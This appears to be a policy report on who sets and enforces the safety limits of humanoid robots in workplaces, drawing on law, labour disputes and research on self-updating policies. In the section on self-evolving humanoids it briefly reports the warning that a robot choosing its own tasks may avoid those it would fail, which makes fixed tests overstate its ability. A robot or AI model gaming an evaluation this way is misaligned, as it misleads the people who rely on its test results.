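Under the regulation, the controls of such a machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must respond appropriately to people and tell operators what it is about to do.

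The most important rule on authority is that the manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment. Afterwards, neither the operators nor the machine may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. So if the assessment requires a robot to stay 1.7 metres from people, a factory manager can't simply reduce the distance to 1 metre. The manufacturer has to reassess the risk, unless the employer modifies the robot so substantially that the employer takes on the manufacturer's duties.

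The regulation also covers what a remote operator may do, at least when a mobile machine is working autonomously. A supervisor elsewhere may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the area where it moves and works, directly or through cameras. These powers do not allow the supervisor to send the robot past the kneeling worker at less than the required distance. The machine must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, and it must not operate while supervision is inactive. An operator who steers the robot's arms through a task is controlling it remotely, which comes under other requirements.

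### Outside checks on learned software

For most machinery, a European manufacturer may check its own compliance. The regulation requires an outside body to check a short list of products, including systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The outside body can refuse the certificate a manufacturer needs before selling the product, a power the integrator and employer lack.

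The requirement covers only safety functions. If a separate controller keeps the robot away from people, the learned policy that moves the robot's arms doesn't perform a safety function, and the outside body would have no duty to examine it. But that policy decides where the robot puts a tote, so the robot could pass every required outside check and still block a fire exit with one.

It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers software that a manufacturer trains to detect people but stops from learning before sale. A broad reading would include it because training produced its rules, while a narrow reading would exclude it because its behaviour stays fixed once the robot is at work. The narrow reading would exempt many person detectors from the outside check, although a detector that has stopped learning can miss a kneeling worker just as easily as one that keeps learning.

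The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for high-risk AI. This category included AI used as a safety component in a product that needed an outside check. Robot makers complained that they would face two overlapping laws. Amendments in 2026 appear to leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, and to let the European Commission add AI requirements there. If so, humanoid makers will mostly deal with one law, but some of its requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

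Other parts of the AI Act still limit what a robot may do at work. Since February 2025 the act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot could probably use its cameras to check whether the kneeling worker is hurt, but its owner could not use it to report which employees seem bored.

European employers must choose equipment that suits the conditions in their workplace and assess the risks to their staff, whatever the manufacturer has already assessed. They can therefore tighten a limit, and sometimes have to. National authorities can order a manufacturer to correct a dangerous product or can take it off the market.

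### The United States

American law relies more on the employer. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires every employer to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, has no standard specifically for robots, humanoid or otherwise, but its general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance also apply. No federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before it is sold.

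To establish that an employer broke the general duty, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible way to reduce it was available. A 129-kilogram robot walking into somebody would easily meet this test. It would be harder to show that the industry recognised the danger of a robot stepping on spilled bearings and dropping a tote if nothing similar had happened before.

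A3's standard R15.06 is the US version of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition follows the new international text, including its gap on walking robots. It is voluntary unless a contract or a rule adopts it, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and that employers should have known about it.

An American employer has more freedom to loosen a safety limit than a European one. If the integrator set a minimum separation of 1.7 metres and the employer reduces it to 1 metre, no federal rule specific to humanoids forbids the change. OSHA may later penalise the employer if the change creates a recognised hazard. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Both are less than the $500,000 Agility charges for a trial.

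OSHA has limited power to stop a robot quickly. If inspectors find an imminent danger and the employer refuses to act, the agency must ask a federal court for an order. Some states run their own programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one. California's inspectors, for example, can prohibit the use of dangerous equipment on the spot. The Georgia warehouse that uses Digit comes under federal OSHA, while BMW's South Carolina plant comes under that state's programme.

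The act also allows something like the Korean exemption. An employer can apply for a variance from an OSHA standard by showing that its own method protects workers equally well. But variances apply only to standards, so an employer cannot get one from the general duty.

### China

China is writing standards while its companies deploy the robots. In early 2026 a standardisation committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. Its six parts cover common foundations, computing for AI, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. A standards system is mainly a plan for which standards to write, so publishing it doesn't by itself limit what any robot may do.

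UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among the companies developing safety standards with research and testing institutes, according to 김. They are working on separate requirements for general, industrial, household and public-service use while collecting trial data. Separate requirements make sense because household robots have to cope with children, which industrial robots normally don't. The companies are helping to set limits that they will have to follow, as Agility and Novanta are doing at ISO. Such companies know the machines best, but they have an interest in limits that their own robots can meet.

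Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended. A recommended standard mostly binds companies that have promised to follow it, so the legal effect of the new system will depend on which of its standards become mandatory. China's Work Safety Law requires employers who introduce new equipment to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train their staff. Like the American general duty, this requirement makes the employer responsible without specifying a distance or a speed.

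The rules may soon matter to many workers. Shanghai alone aims to have 8,000 humanoids in its factories by 2028, according to 星島日報, about 400 times as many as the South Korean exemption covers.

### A dispute inside a manufacturer

All these laws treat the manufacturer as a single party, but its engineers and managers may disagree about a limit. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. Figure made the robots that BMW used in South Carolina.

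Gruendel alleges that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to his legal complaint, a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company heavily cut back a safety plan it had presented to investors and dismissed him in September 2025, days after he made his most direct and best-documented complaints.

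Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It called his allegations falsehoods and promised to discredit them in court. No court had ruled on the claims by the end of 2025.

If Gruendel's account is right, his job was to propose limits, but he had no power to keep them in force once senior managers disagreed. California law bars employers from retaliating against employees who report unsafe practices. That may help a safety manager who loses his job, but it doesn't let him block the sale of a robot.

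The Machinery Regulation doesn't create such a power either. It requires the manufacturer to carry out a risk assessment, but doesn't require an independent person inside the company to approve it. European law on medical devices goes further, normally requiring manufacturers to have a qualified person responsible for compliance and forbidding them to disadvantage that person for doing the job properly. A similar rule for humanoids would give a safety manager a stronger position, though senior managers would still control the budget and choose whom to appoint.

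### Powers that nobody clearly holds

When the bearings spill, the manufacturer and the integrator have already set the distance the robot must keep from the worker. The employer may tighten that limit by taking the robot out of service until someone has cleared the floor. In the EU, the remote operator may not loosen that limit.

The law is much less clear about who decides what the robot should do within its limits. The robot could wait, go around the worker or put the tote down, all while staying at least 1.7 metres away, and no law described here assigns that choice to anyone. The manufacturer can argue that it assessed the carrying of totes, and the integrator can argue that it assumed a dry, clear floor. The employer's duty is the broadest because it covers the workplace every day and doesn't end when the robot is sold. But the employer may be unable to change how the learned policy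 behaves, and the manufacturer, which can, doesn't know that there are bearings on the floor.

The law is least clear about who can suspend a limit in an emergency. South Korea's committee can suspend a rule for a named project after an application, and OSHA can grant a variance after reviewing one, but both procedures are too slow to help a worker whose leg is trapped under a shelf. In the EU, the manufacturer could build in a rescue mode and assess its risks before sale, but only for emergencies it foresaw. In other emergencies, nobody at the site has clear authority to switch off the limit, even when a careful person would want to.

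After an accident, investigators and courts still have to decide which hazards someone should have foreseen. Companies therefore have a reason to describe the intended use narrowly, so that more events fall outside it. A manufacturer could write that its robot is only for clean, dry floors without loose objects. That might help the manufacturer in court after the spill, but the employer would still need to decide what the robot should do while the worker picks up the bearings.

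## What workers can decide

So far, this report has described the worker among the bearings as someone protected by limits that other people set. She also has some authority of her own, which she exercises partly alone and partly through colleagues who represent her. The forms of this authority differ greatly in what happens when workers object, though people often call them all "a say".

| Degree of say | What it gives workers | If they object | Where it exists |
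|---|---|---|---|
| Information | They learn of the plan and its risks | The employer can go ahead | EU and German law |
| Consultation | The employer must hear them before deciding | The employer can go ahead after listening | EU and German law |
| Joint decision | Neither side can decide alone | A committee with a neutral chair decides | German law, on some subjects |
| Veto over introduction | No robot enters without their agreement | The robot stays out | Some union contracts |
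| Right to stop or leave | A worker can interrupt dangerous work or get away from it | The work stops, at least for that worker | EU and US law |

### From information to a veto

The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to inform workers about risks and protective measures. When employers introduce new technology, they must also consult workers or their representatives on how the choice of equipment affects health and safety. An employer who plans to buy a humanoid robot therefore has to consult them about risks such as the robot falling on someone, but doesn't have to follow their advice.

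German law goes further through the works council, which employees elect at their own workplace. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must tell the council in good time about planned equipment and procedures, including any use of AI, and discuss them with the council early enough for objections to affect the plan. A council that has to assess an AI system no longer needs to prove that it requires an outside expert. This is useful when a robot runs on a learned policy, which few council members could assess themselves.

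The council decides some subjects jointly with the employer. One is the introduction and use of equipment for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A humanoid's cameras almost certainly qualify, so the council at BMW's Leipzig plant probably shares the decision on introducing and using AEON. The council also shares decisions on accident prevention wherever safety law leaves the employer a choice of measures. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

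Neither law gives workers a general veto over new machines, but a union can win one in a contract. The 2018 contract for dockworkers on the American east coast banned fully automated equipment. It allowed semi-automated equipment only after the union and the employers agreed on staffing.

### The dispute at Hyundai

In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea claimed a veto over robots, saying it would "reject the deployment of robots on production lines without an agreement with ...", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns*. The union was responding to the robotics strategy that Hyundai Motor Group had presented in Las Vegas on 5 January. A Boston Dynamics press release (2026) described the robots as human-centred machines that would assist people. The group plans to put more than 25,000 robots, including Atlas,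 into Hyundai and Kia plants, according to 정, in *현대차 노조 “AI 도입, 노동자 대체 수단 안돼”*.

Once wage talks began in May, the union asked for less. *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령* (설, 2026) reports that the union demanded that the company consult it before introducing AI or robots and guarantee jobs and working conditions. Korean negotiators distinguish this kind of consultation, *hyeobui*, from agreement, *habui*.

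In June the company answered that existing law, including the AI Basic Act, already protected workers well enough, and that it was too early to judge what AI would do to jobs. 정's *현대차 노조, 특근 거부 돌입…7월 2일 임협 재개가 분수령* reports that 92% of those voting on 24 June backed a strike. From 6 July members refused overtime and Saturday shifts. They stopped work for two hours per shift on 13–15 July, and for four hours on 20–22 and 29–31 July. On 21 August they held their first full-day strike in a decade, which lasted eight hours according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor and management reach tentative wage agreement after 111 days* (2026). The year's strikes totalled 60 hours per shift and reduced production by about 55,200 vehicles, by industry estimates.

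Robots were one cause of the July stoppages at Hyundai Motor, but probably not the main one. Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, presented the stoppages as a strike against humanoids, but the union also wanted 30% of the previous year's net profit as a bonus, which would have cost more than 3 trillion won. Asia Today's *판매 회복 급한 현대차…200만대 붕괴에 파업 변수까지* calls the bonus demand the biggest point of dispute. Insider.gr's *Hyundai Motor* (2026) attributes the August deadlock mainly to pay and retirement age.

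The order of events also supports this. 이 reports in *'기본급 7만9000원' 거부한 현대차 노조…미래사업 협의체는 합의* that on 2 July, eleven days before the first stoppage, the two sides agreed in outline that the company would consult the union on new businesses and on staffing matters that affect jobs. The dispute continued for more than seven weeks after that, during which the union held all its strikes and the company raised its pay offer.

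Hyundai's production workers earn part of their income from overtime and night shifts, which automation could reduce. The union therefore wanted a fixed monthly wage, which would protect members' income even if robots took over some of their hours.

### What the union got

The two sides reached a tentative deal on 25 August.

| Issue | What the union wanted | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI | In January, no robots without agreement; in the talks, compulsory prior consultation | Shared information, a joint response to change, further talks on jobs |
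| Jobs | Guarantees and new hiring | 500 new production workers by 2028 |
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more, on top of seniority rises | 100,000 won more, including seniority rises |
| Bonus | 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won |
| Fixed monthly wage | Full introduction | Longer-term discussions |
| Retirement | A later age, tied to the state pension | A later age only if the law changes |

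The reported terms contain no veto. 이 writes in *현대차 노사, '성과급 400%+1270만원' 잠정합의* that the company will share its progress on new technology openly and that both sides consider robotics necessary for competitiveness. The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) adds that there will be further discussions on employment when the company launches new businesses. Both reports summarise the clause without quoting it, so the duty to consult could be somewhat stronger or weaker than they suggest. But neither mentions a procedure for resolving disagreements, such as Germany's conciliation committee, and "joint response" could mean many things.

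The union lost on robots compared with its January statement. It got roughly the consultation it had demanded in bargaining, but no general guarantee of jobs. The consultation may add little, because South Korean law already requires larger employers to discuss new machinery with a labour-management council. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) presents the deal as a trade between the pace of automation and job security. The 500 new jobs are the most concrete part of that trade, although they equal only about 1.3% of the union's membership.

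Hyundai Motor union members approved the tentative wage agreement on 31 August by 19,183 votes to 11,914 (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). The union had 39,638 members at the time.

Even a veto by the Korean union might not have kept Atlas off its first production line, because Hyundai plans to start in Georgia in 2028 and the union doesn't represent the workers there.

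### The case for and against a veto

Hyundai's management argued that the move to electric cars and AI makes changes in production and more efficient staffing unavoidable. If a competitor automates and Hyundai can't, the plant may lose orders, and the jobs the veto protected may disappear anyway. Employers can also argue that they are legally responsible for accidents, and that a veto would block robots that spare people heavy lifting. There is also a real risk that a union could hold up a useful robot to get a better bonus when it negotiates over robots and pay together, as happened at Hyundai.

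The union said that AI must not become a means of replacing workers, and that both sides should prepare together for its effects on jobs. If, as the company argues, nobody can yet foresee those effects, workers have a good reason to want to be able to delay the decision until somebody can.

An employer who expects humanoids to save money also has a strong reason to go ahead despite objections raised in a consultation. Asia Today reports industry estimates of about 200 million won to buy a humanoid and up to 15 million won a year to run it, while some long-serving production workers earn close to 200 million won a year. A robot that fully replaced one of them would pay for itself in about 13 months. No humanoid can do that yet, and the robots at ZhaoFeng take more than twice as long as a skilled worker.

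For safety questions, the German arrangement seems better than a veto. A neutral chair can ask whether a robot is safe enough without also having to settle the bonus. An employer who wants to move quickly will dislike the delay but can't ignore the council.

### From the introduction to the shop floor

A union can agree to a robot's introduction without deciding how close the robot may come to a worker from behind. None of the reported Hyundai terms concern speed, distance or stopping. The employer may also move the robot to other work later, as in the earlier example of a robot moved from totes to hot castings.

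Workers who have a say over whether a robot is introduced can still influence how it behaves by making their consent conditional. They might ask for a wider separation distance in narrow aisles, a stop button on every robot and a ban on using camera recordings for discipline. A German works council can put such conditions into a works agreement, which binds the employer. A union that bargains only over jobs and pay will have no such rules when the robot meets a situation its training didn't cover.

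Some people on the floor, such as a subcontractor's cleaners, may have no part in the negotiation, even though a falling robot is as dangerous to them as to union members. Hyundai refused to discuss subcontractors' employees in the wage talks, arguing that those workers were not a party to the talks.

Very few people have shared an open floor with a humanoid, so the best field studies of workers' views concern other robots. Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi followed a wheeled delivery robot in an American hospital for 15 months and published their findings in 2008. Staff who cared for new mothers generally liked it, while staff on busier medical wards resented its interruptions and found it in their way. A single vote on whether the hospital should have the robot would not have shown this difference, because the problem was how the robot behaved in particular corridors.

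Sauppé and Mutlu (2015) observed and interviewed people at three factories that used Baxter, a stationary robot with two arms and a screen for a face. Workers relied on the robot's cues to tell what it was about to do and to feel safe near it. Both studies are small and predate today's learned policies, but they suggest that workers care about matters such as who gives way in a corridor, which the Hyundai deal doesn't appear to cover.

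### The right to stop or leave

The right to interrupt dangerous work is the only say workers have that they can exercise alone and immediately. Under the EU framework directive, workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not suffer for it. If they can't reach a supervisor, they may take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others with the technical means they have, and the employer may not penalise them unless they were careless or negligent. Pressing a robot's stop button to protect a colleague would clearly count as such a step.

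American workers have a narrower right to refuse dangerous work. A regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects an employee who refuses a task in good faith, has no reasonable alternative and has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem. A reasonable person must also agree that there is a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time to call in an inspector.

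The US Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980 in a case about a Whirlpool plant in Ohio. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a mesh screen hung beneath overhead conveyors, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. That death made their fear easy to justify. A worker who refuses to go near a humanoid that has never hurt anyone would find it much harder to show a real danger of death, even if the robot regularly comes too close.

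South Korean law also lets workers stop work and leave when they are in imminent danger, so Hyundai's employees have this right whatever their union negotiated. The right does not cover many of the problems described so far. A tote in front of a fire exit is not an imminent danger until there is a fire, and a worker kneeling with her back to a robot can't move away from it if she hasn't noticed it.

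An employer can grant a broader right. At Toyota, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve it in time. Nobody has to prove that the problem is dangerous. If workers needlessly stopped a humanoid ten times in an eight-hour shift, for two minutes each time, the employer would lose about 4% of the robot's working time. That seems a small loss while people have so little experience with humanoids on open floors. It is harder to decide whether the nearest worker should also direct what the robot does next.

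How a worker stops the robot also affects who can restart it. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires someone to reset the device by hand where it was pressed, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. A remote operator therefore can't cancel a stop made with the button on the robot. If the worker only calls out "stop", and the robot treats this as an ordinary instruction, the operator may be able to make it walk again.

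## Updates and learning after the robot is at work

An employer and a works council may agree on a separation distance, a lower speed in narrow aisles and a stop button on every robot. A year later, the robots may behave quite differently, but the agreement and the integrator's risk assessment still describe them as they were when they arrived. The manufacturer may have replaced the learned policy four times, the wrist joints may have worn, and the robots may now load a machine as well as carry totes.

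### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Who starts it | What the first assessment may no longer describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's software update | A new policy reaches the whole fleet overnight | Manufacturer | Arm paths and reactions to people |
| Retraining on data from the site | Engineers record failed grasps at one plant and train on them | Integrator or manufacturer | Behaviour in situations missing from the new data |
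| New task | A robot that carried totes starts carrying hot castings | Employer | Hazards of the load, the tool and the place |
| Learning on the robot | The robot adjusts its own policy after each shift | The robot's software, as its manufacturer designed it | Anything the learning can alter |

A software update has a date and a version number, but a new task may have neither, because an employer can assign one to a robot with a vision-language-action model by typing an instruction. When learning happens on the robot, two robots of the same make and model can come to behave differently, so a test of one is weak evidence of how the other will behave.

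### What the review of self-improving humanoids found

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, reviewed methods that let a robot improve after it has started work. They count a change as self-evolution if it comes from the robot's experience, lasts, and involves some initiative by the robot. They describe four mechanisms:

- In self-learning, the robot gains skills from new experience while trying to keep its old ones.
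- In self-adaptation, it adjusts to a change it did not cause, such as a worn joint or a heavier load.
- In self-optimization, it improves a skill it already has, for example by trying variations in a simulator.
- In self-generation, it creates its own practice material, and sometimes its own tasks and goals.

HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms, can teach an arm a task in 1 to 2.5 hours. The arm starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises on the real task while a person corrects it. By the end, it succeeds every time and works 1.8 times as fast as arms that learned by imitation from the same amount of human data. Without the corrections, its success rate falls to 49%, even with ten times as many demonstrations.

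Humanoids can also learn quickly. The TTT-Parkour system scans unfamiliar terrain, rebuilds it in a simulator and retrains the robot's policy there, all in under ten minutes. But Nguyen and colleagues classify only two of their 11 entries for methods demonstrated on humanoids as started by the robot itself, and both of those learn offline. So in the published work on humanoids, people still supply the data and control for any learning during operation.

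The review proposes five layers of protection. The first limits how far one update may change the robot, and the second tests the update in a simulator or a learned model of the world. The third rejects an update that worsens any protected safety skill, and the fourth checks the robot's goals against what its operator wants. The fifth lets people pause learning, return to an earlier version and lock critical components.

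The evidence for these layers is uneven. For the first layer, the review cites a Unitree G1 that crossed a 20-centimetre-wide beam twenty times without failing. This result shows how the robot moves under one controller, but not whether a later update would be safe. For the third layer, the reviewers know of no humanoid system that explicitly prevents updates from weakening safety skills.

Averages can hide such a loss. The review proposes a forgetting rate, the drop in each skill from its best earlier level, averaged across all skills. Suppose a robot has 20 skills, and an update lowers its success at pulling back from a person's hands from 99% to 59% but leaves the other 19 unchanged. The forgetting rate is 40/20 = 2 percentage points, which looks harmless.

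The second layer also becomes less reliable as the robot ages, because a simulator that models a new wrist may approve a movement that a worn one can't make safely. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while its surroundings and body both change. They also warn that a fixed test can overstate the ability of a robot that chooses its own tasks, since the robot may avoid those it would fail.

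### Who releases, tests, refuses and reverses an update

The manufacturer normally decides which updates to release, because it holds the code and the training data. It can test a new version in simulation and on its own robots, but not in every customer's workplace. The integrator knows the workplace, but its contract may have ended with the installation. The employer has a continuing duty to keep the workplace safe, but often has the least ability to test a neural network.

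A trial at the site reveals only frequent faults. If a new version does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, one robot running it 16 hours a day for a week has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the manufacturer sends that version to 1,000 robots at once, it should expect one or two such events on the first day. A gradual release limits the harm, but the people beside the first robots bear more of the risk and should be told so.

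Whether an employer may refuse an update depends largely on the contract. Refusing may mean losing technical support or leaving a security hole open. In Germany, a works council could probably claim a share in decisions about updates that affect accident prevention, and it would be wise to write this into the works agreement.

To go back to the old version, someone needs a stored copy, permission to install it and good reason to think it still fits the robot. If a technician has since fitted a new gripper, a robot running the old version may drop things. Going back also restores the old faults. Many of the systems in the review keep the main model fixed and put each change in a small added module, which is easier to remove. Even so, the employer should be able to take the robots out of service without waiting for the manufacturer.

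European law will at least require some records. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation discussed earlier, requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of software changes. The machine must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. But the log is only for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so an employer who wants it for an internal investigation should ask for access in the contract.

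### Better grasping, different arm paths

Suppose a worker sits across a bench from a humanoid and takes parts from it. The integrator expected any contact to be between the robot's forearm and the worker's chest. For an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, the contact formula gives a speed limit of 0.84 metres per second for chest contact, so the integrator set the safety controller's limit to 0.8.

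An update then raises grasping success from 94% to 98%, so at 1,000 grasps a day, failures fall from 60 to 20. This makes the job safer in one way, because the worker reaches in less often to clear a dropped part.

However, the new policy approaches the parts from higher up, and the forearm now passes the worker's face. The same formula allows only 0.16 metres per second for contact with the face. The safety controller still enforces a limit of 0.8, five times that speed. It is working as the integrator set it, but it has no information about which part of the body the arm might hit.

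This update would pass a test that counts successful grasps, but it would fail one that measures arm paths if the arm always took the high route. If the arm took that route in only one grasp in 500, it would do so about twice a day in normal work, yet a trial of 300 grasps would miss the problem 55% of the time.

The employer could keep the old version and accept its 40 extra failures a day, or slow every movement to 0.16 metres per second. It would be better for the integrator to program the safety controller to keep the arm out of the space around the worker's face, which would also protect the worker after later updates. The integrator would then have to measure grasping again, since the new policy might do badly when the controller blocks the path it would normally take.

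### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

In EU law, a person who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. The European Union defines this as a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market or in service, that meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
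3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

An employer or integrator that makes such a change must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare on its own responsibility that the machine complies. If the machine is part of a larger installation, these duties apply only to the machines the change affects. Ordinary repairs don't count as such a change if the machine still meets the safety requirements.

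The third condition makes the definition rather narrow. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, the definition depended on whether the change affected the machine's compliance with safety requirements. Under the adopted text, the remedy matters as well as the danger. Suppose the integrator had itself retrained the bench robot in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned. It would probably become the manufacturer if it made the robot safe again with a light curtain wired into the safety controller, but probably not if it only lowered an existing speed setting, even though the hazard would be the same. This gives integrators a reason to prefer remedies that leave the safety control system alone, even when another remedy would work better.

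An integrator that also resells the robot may become subject to the manufacturer's duties more easily, because importers and distributors take on those duties if they sell a machine under their own name or modify it in a way that might affect its compliance.

The manufacturer's planned updates are not substantial modifications, because they don't meet the first condition. Under the regulation, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen updates and intended learning. This partly answers the question, left open by Nguyen and colleagues, of who is responsible for behaviour that a robot has learned by itself. But the definition sets no standard for how specific a plan must be. A plan to improve grasping might cover the path past the worker's face, even if the manufacturer never considered that path.

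The Commission is due to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A Northern Ireland Assembly summary lists monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents among the requirements, and both would help reveal a bad update. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that AI safety components have no equivalent binding rules until then. Volvo plans to give its humanoids assigned work at Ghent in 2027, so their first updates may fall within this gap.

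### Fixing the policy or updating it continuously

The case for fixing the policy at approval is that evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Suppose 100 robots work 16 hours a day. With monthly updates, each version runs for about 48,000 hours. By the 3/*T* rule, a month without an injury shows only that the injury rate is below about 62 per million hours. A year without an injury on the same version gives 584,000 hours, which lowers the bound to about 5. Some evidence should carry over when an update is small, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much.

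Keeping a policy fixed also preserves its faults. In the tests by Song and colleagues, GR00T N1.6 failed to give way in about 11% of its conflicts with people while sorting waste. If a manufacturer had a reliable correction, it would be hard to justify withholding it for a year to keep the paperwork valid. Even with a fixed policy, the robot's joints wear and its surroundings change. Some fixed policies also adapt as they run. SplitAdapter, another system in the review, estimates how heavy a load is and adjusts the robot's movements without changing the policy's weights. With a 6-kilogram load, which was outside its training range, it completed 93.3% of tasks, compared with 60% for a simpler method.

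Continuous updating repairs faults sooner, but HIL-SERL can produce a new policy in an afternoon, faster than anyone can carefully assess the site. Nguyen and colleagues note that robot-safety standards assume fixed behaviour and give no clear way to recertify a robot as it changes. Fast updates are easier to defend when a separate controller prevents serious injuries, but that controller's settings can depend on how the robot moved under the old policy, as in the bench robot example.

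### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer and a regulator can instead agree before approval on which changes the manufacturer may make later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows this for medical devices that use AI. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the agency authorises the changes as part of the first marketing application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

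Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the intended changes; the method for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects. Changes within the plan need no new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new application. The EU treats planned updates similarly, except that for most machinery no outside body has to approve the manufacturer's plan.

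For the bench robot, a plan might allow new grasping policies for the same parts, but no new tools, loads or places. The speed and force limits would stay the same, and the safety controller would still keep the arm away from the worker's face. Each new version would also have to give way to people as reliably as the one first approved. If the approved version gives way in 99% of conflicts and a new one in only 97%, testers need about 600 conflicts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one staged conflict a minute, that takes ten hours per version, which seems practical.

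Each update has to be compared with the version first approved. If each monthly update may be one percentage point worse than the one before it, the robot can become 12 points worse in a year without breaking the rule. Limiting the size of each update, as the review's first layer does, doesn't prevent this.

Plans of this kind probably suit medical software better than robots. A company can run a new version of an image-reading program on thousands of stored scans and compare the answers. But recordings of a robot running its old policy can't fully show how people will react to a new one, especially if workers have learned to predict the robot's movements and it suddenly reaches from another direction. Some testing therefore has to happen at the bench, with the people who work there.

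A plan also protects people only from the kinds of change that its writers thought to limit. If they had required better grasping and unchanged speed but set no limit on where the arm may go, the plan would have allowed the path past the worker's face.

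## Who should decide when no rule fits

A robot will sometimes face a situation that nobody considered, however carefully its manufacturer plans updates. Suppose a humanoid is carrying a tote down an aisle 1.2 metres wide and finds a worker collapsed on the floor ahead. Two colleagues are bringing a stretcher and can only approach from behind the robot. The robot takes up 0.6 metres in the middle of the aisle, leaving 0.3 metres on each side.

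The stretcher can't get past unless the robot moves, but if the robot backs out, it may hit the rescuers or fall on them. Its instructions cover carrying totes and keeping away from people, but not clearing the way for a rescue. Delay is also dangerous, because if the worker's heart has stopped, her chance of survival falls by very roughly 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute without resuscitation. Pressing the stop button may make things worse, because a robot like Digit 5 could sit down and leave 129 kilograms of unpowered machinery in the aisle.

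### Four candidates

The manufacturer could settle the matter with a fixed rule, chosen before the robot is sold.

1. People have little time to think in an emergency, so somebody should make the decision beforehand.
2. The manufacturer knows what the robot can do and can test a rule in thousands of simulated emergencies.
3. People who work near the robot can learn a fixed rule and predict what the robot will do.
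4. Therefore, the manufacturer should choose the rule.

Aviation has a similar arrangement for collision avoidance systems, which steer aircraft away from each other. Pilots defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies, but they can override it, and there are policies for when they should (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*).

The second premise is the weak one, because the manufacturer can only simulate emergencies that somebody has imagined. The rule "Stop if a person is on the floor" works for most falls but not in this aisle, where a stopped robot blocks the way. "Back away from anyone on the floor" would clear the aisle but could send the robot into the stretcher. The manufacturer also has a reason to prefer stopping, since it is easier to blame a robot for a collision than for blocking an aisle and making a death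 more likely.

Another candidate is the nearest person.

1. The nearest person can see whether the worker is breathing and hear where the rescuers are.
2. That person can act within seconds, without a network connection.
3. In an emergency, knowing the scene matters more than knowing the robot.
4. Therefore, the nearest person should decide.

The third premise is doubtful when the robot is heavy and can fall. Someone who shoves it aside or tells it to squeeze past may not know how easily it tips over with a load. "The nearest person" also has to mean the nearest one who is able to help and knows enough about the robot, since the person literally nearest is the worker on the floor. The employer then has to decide in advance who qualifies.

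A company could instead leave the decision to a remote operator.

1. The operator has trained on the robot and knows its abilities.
2. The operator can see the aisle through the robot's cameras and talk to the people in it.
3. The company knows who was on duty, so it can ask that person to explain the decision.
4. Therefore, the remote operator should decide.

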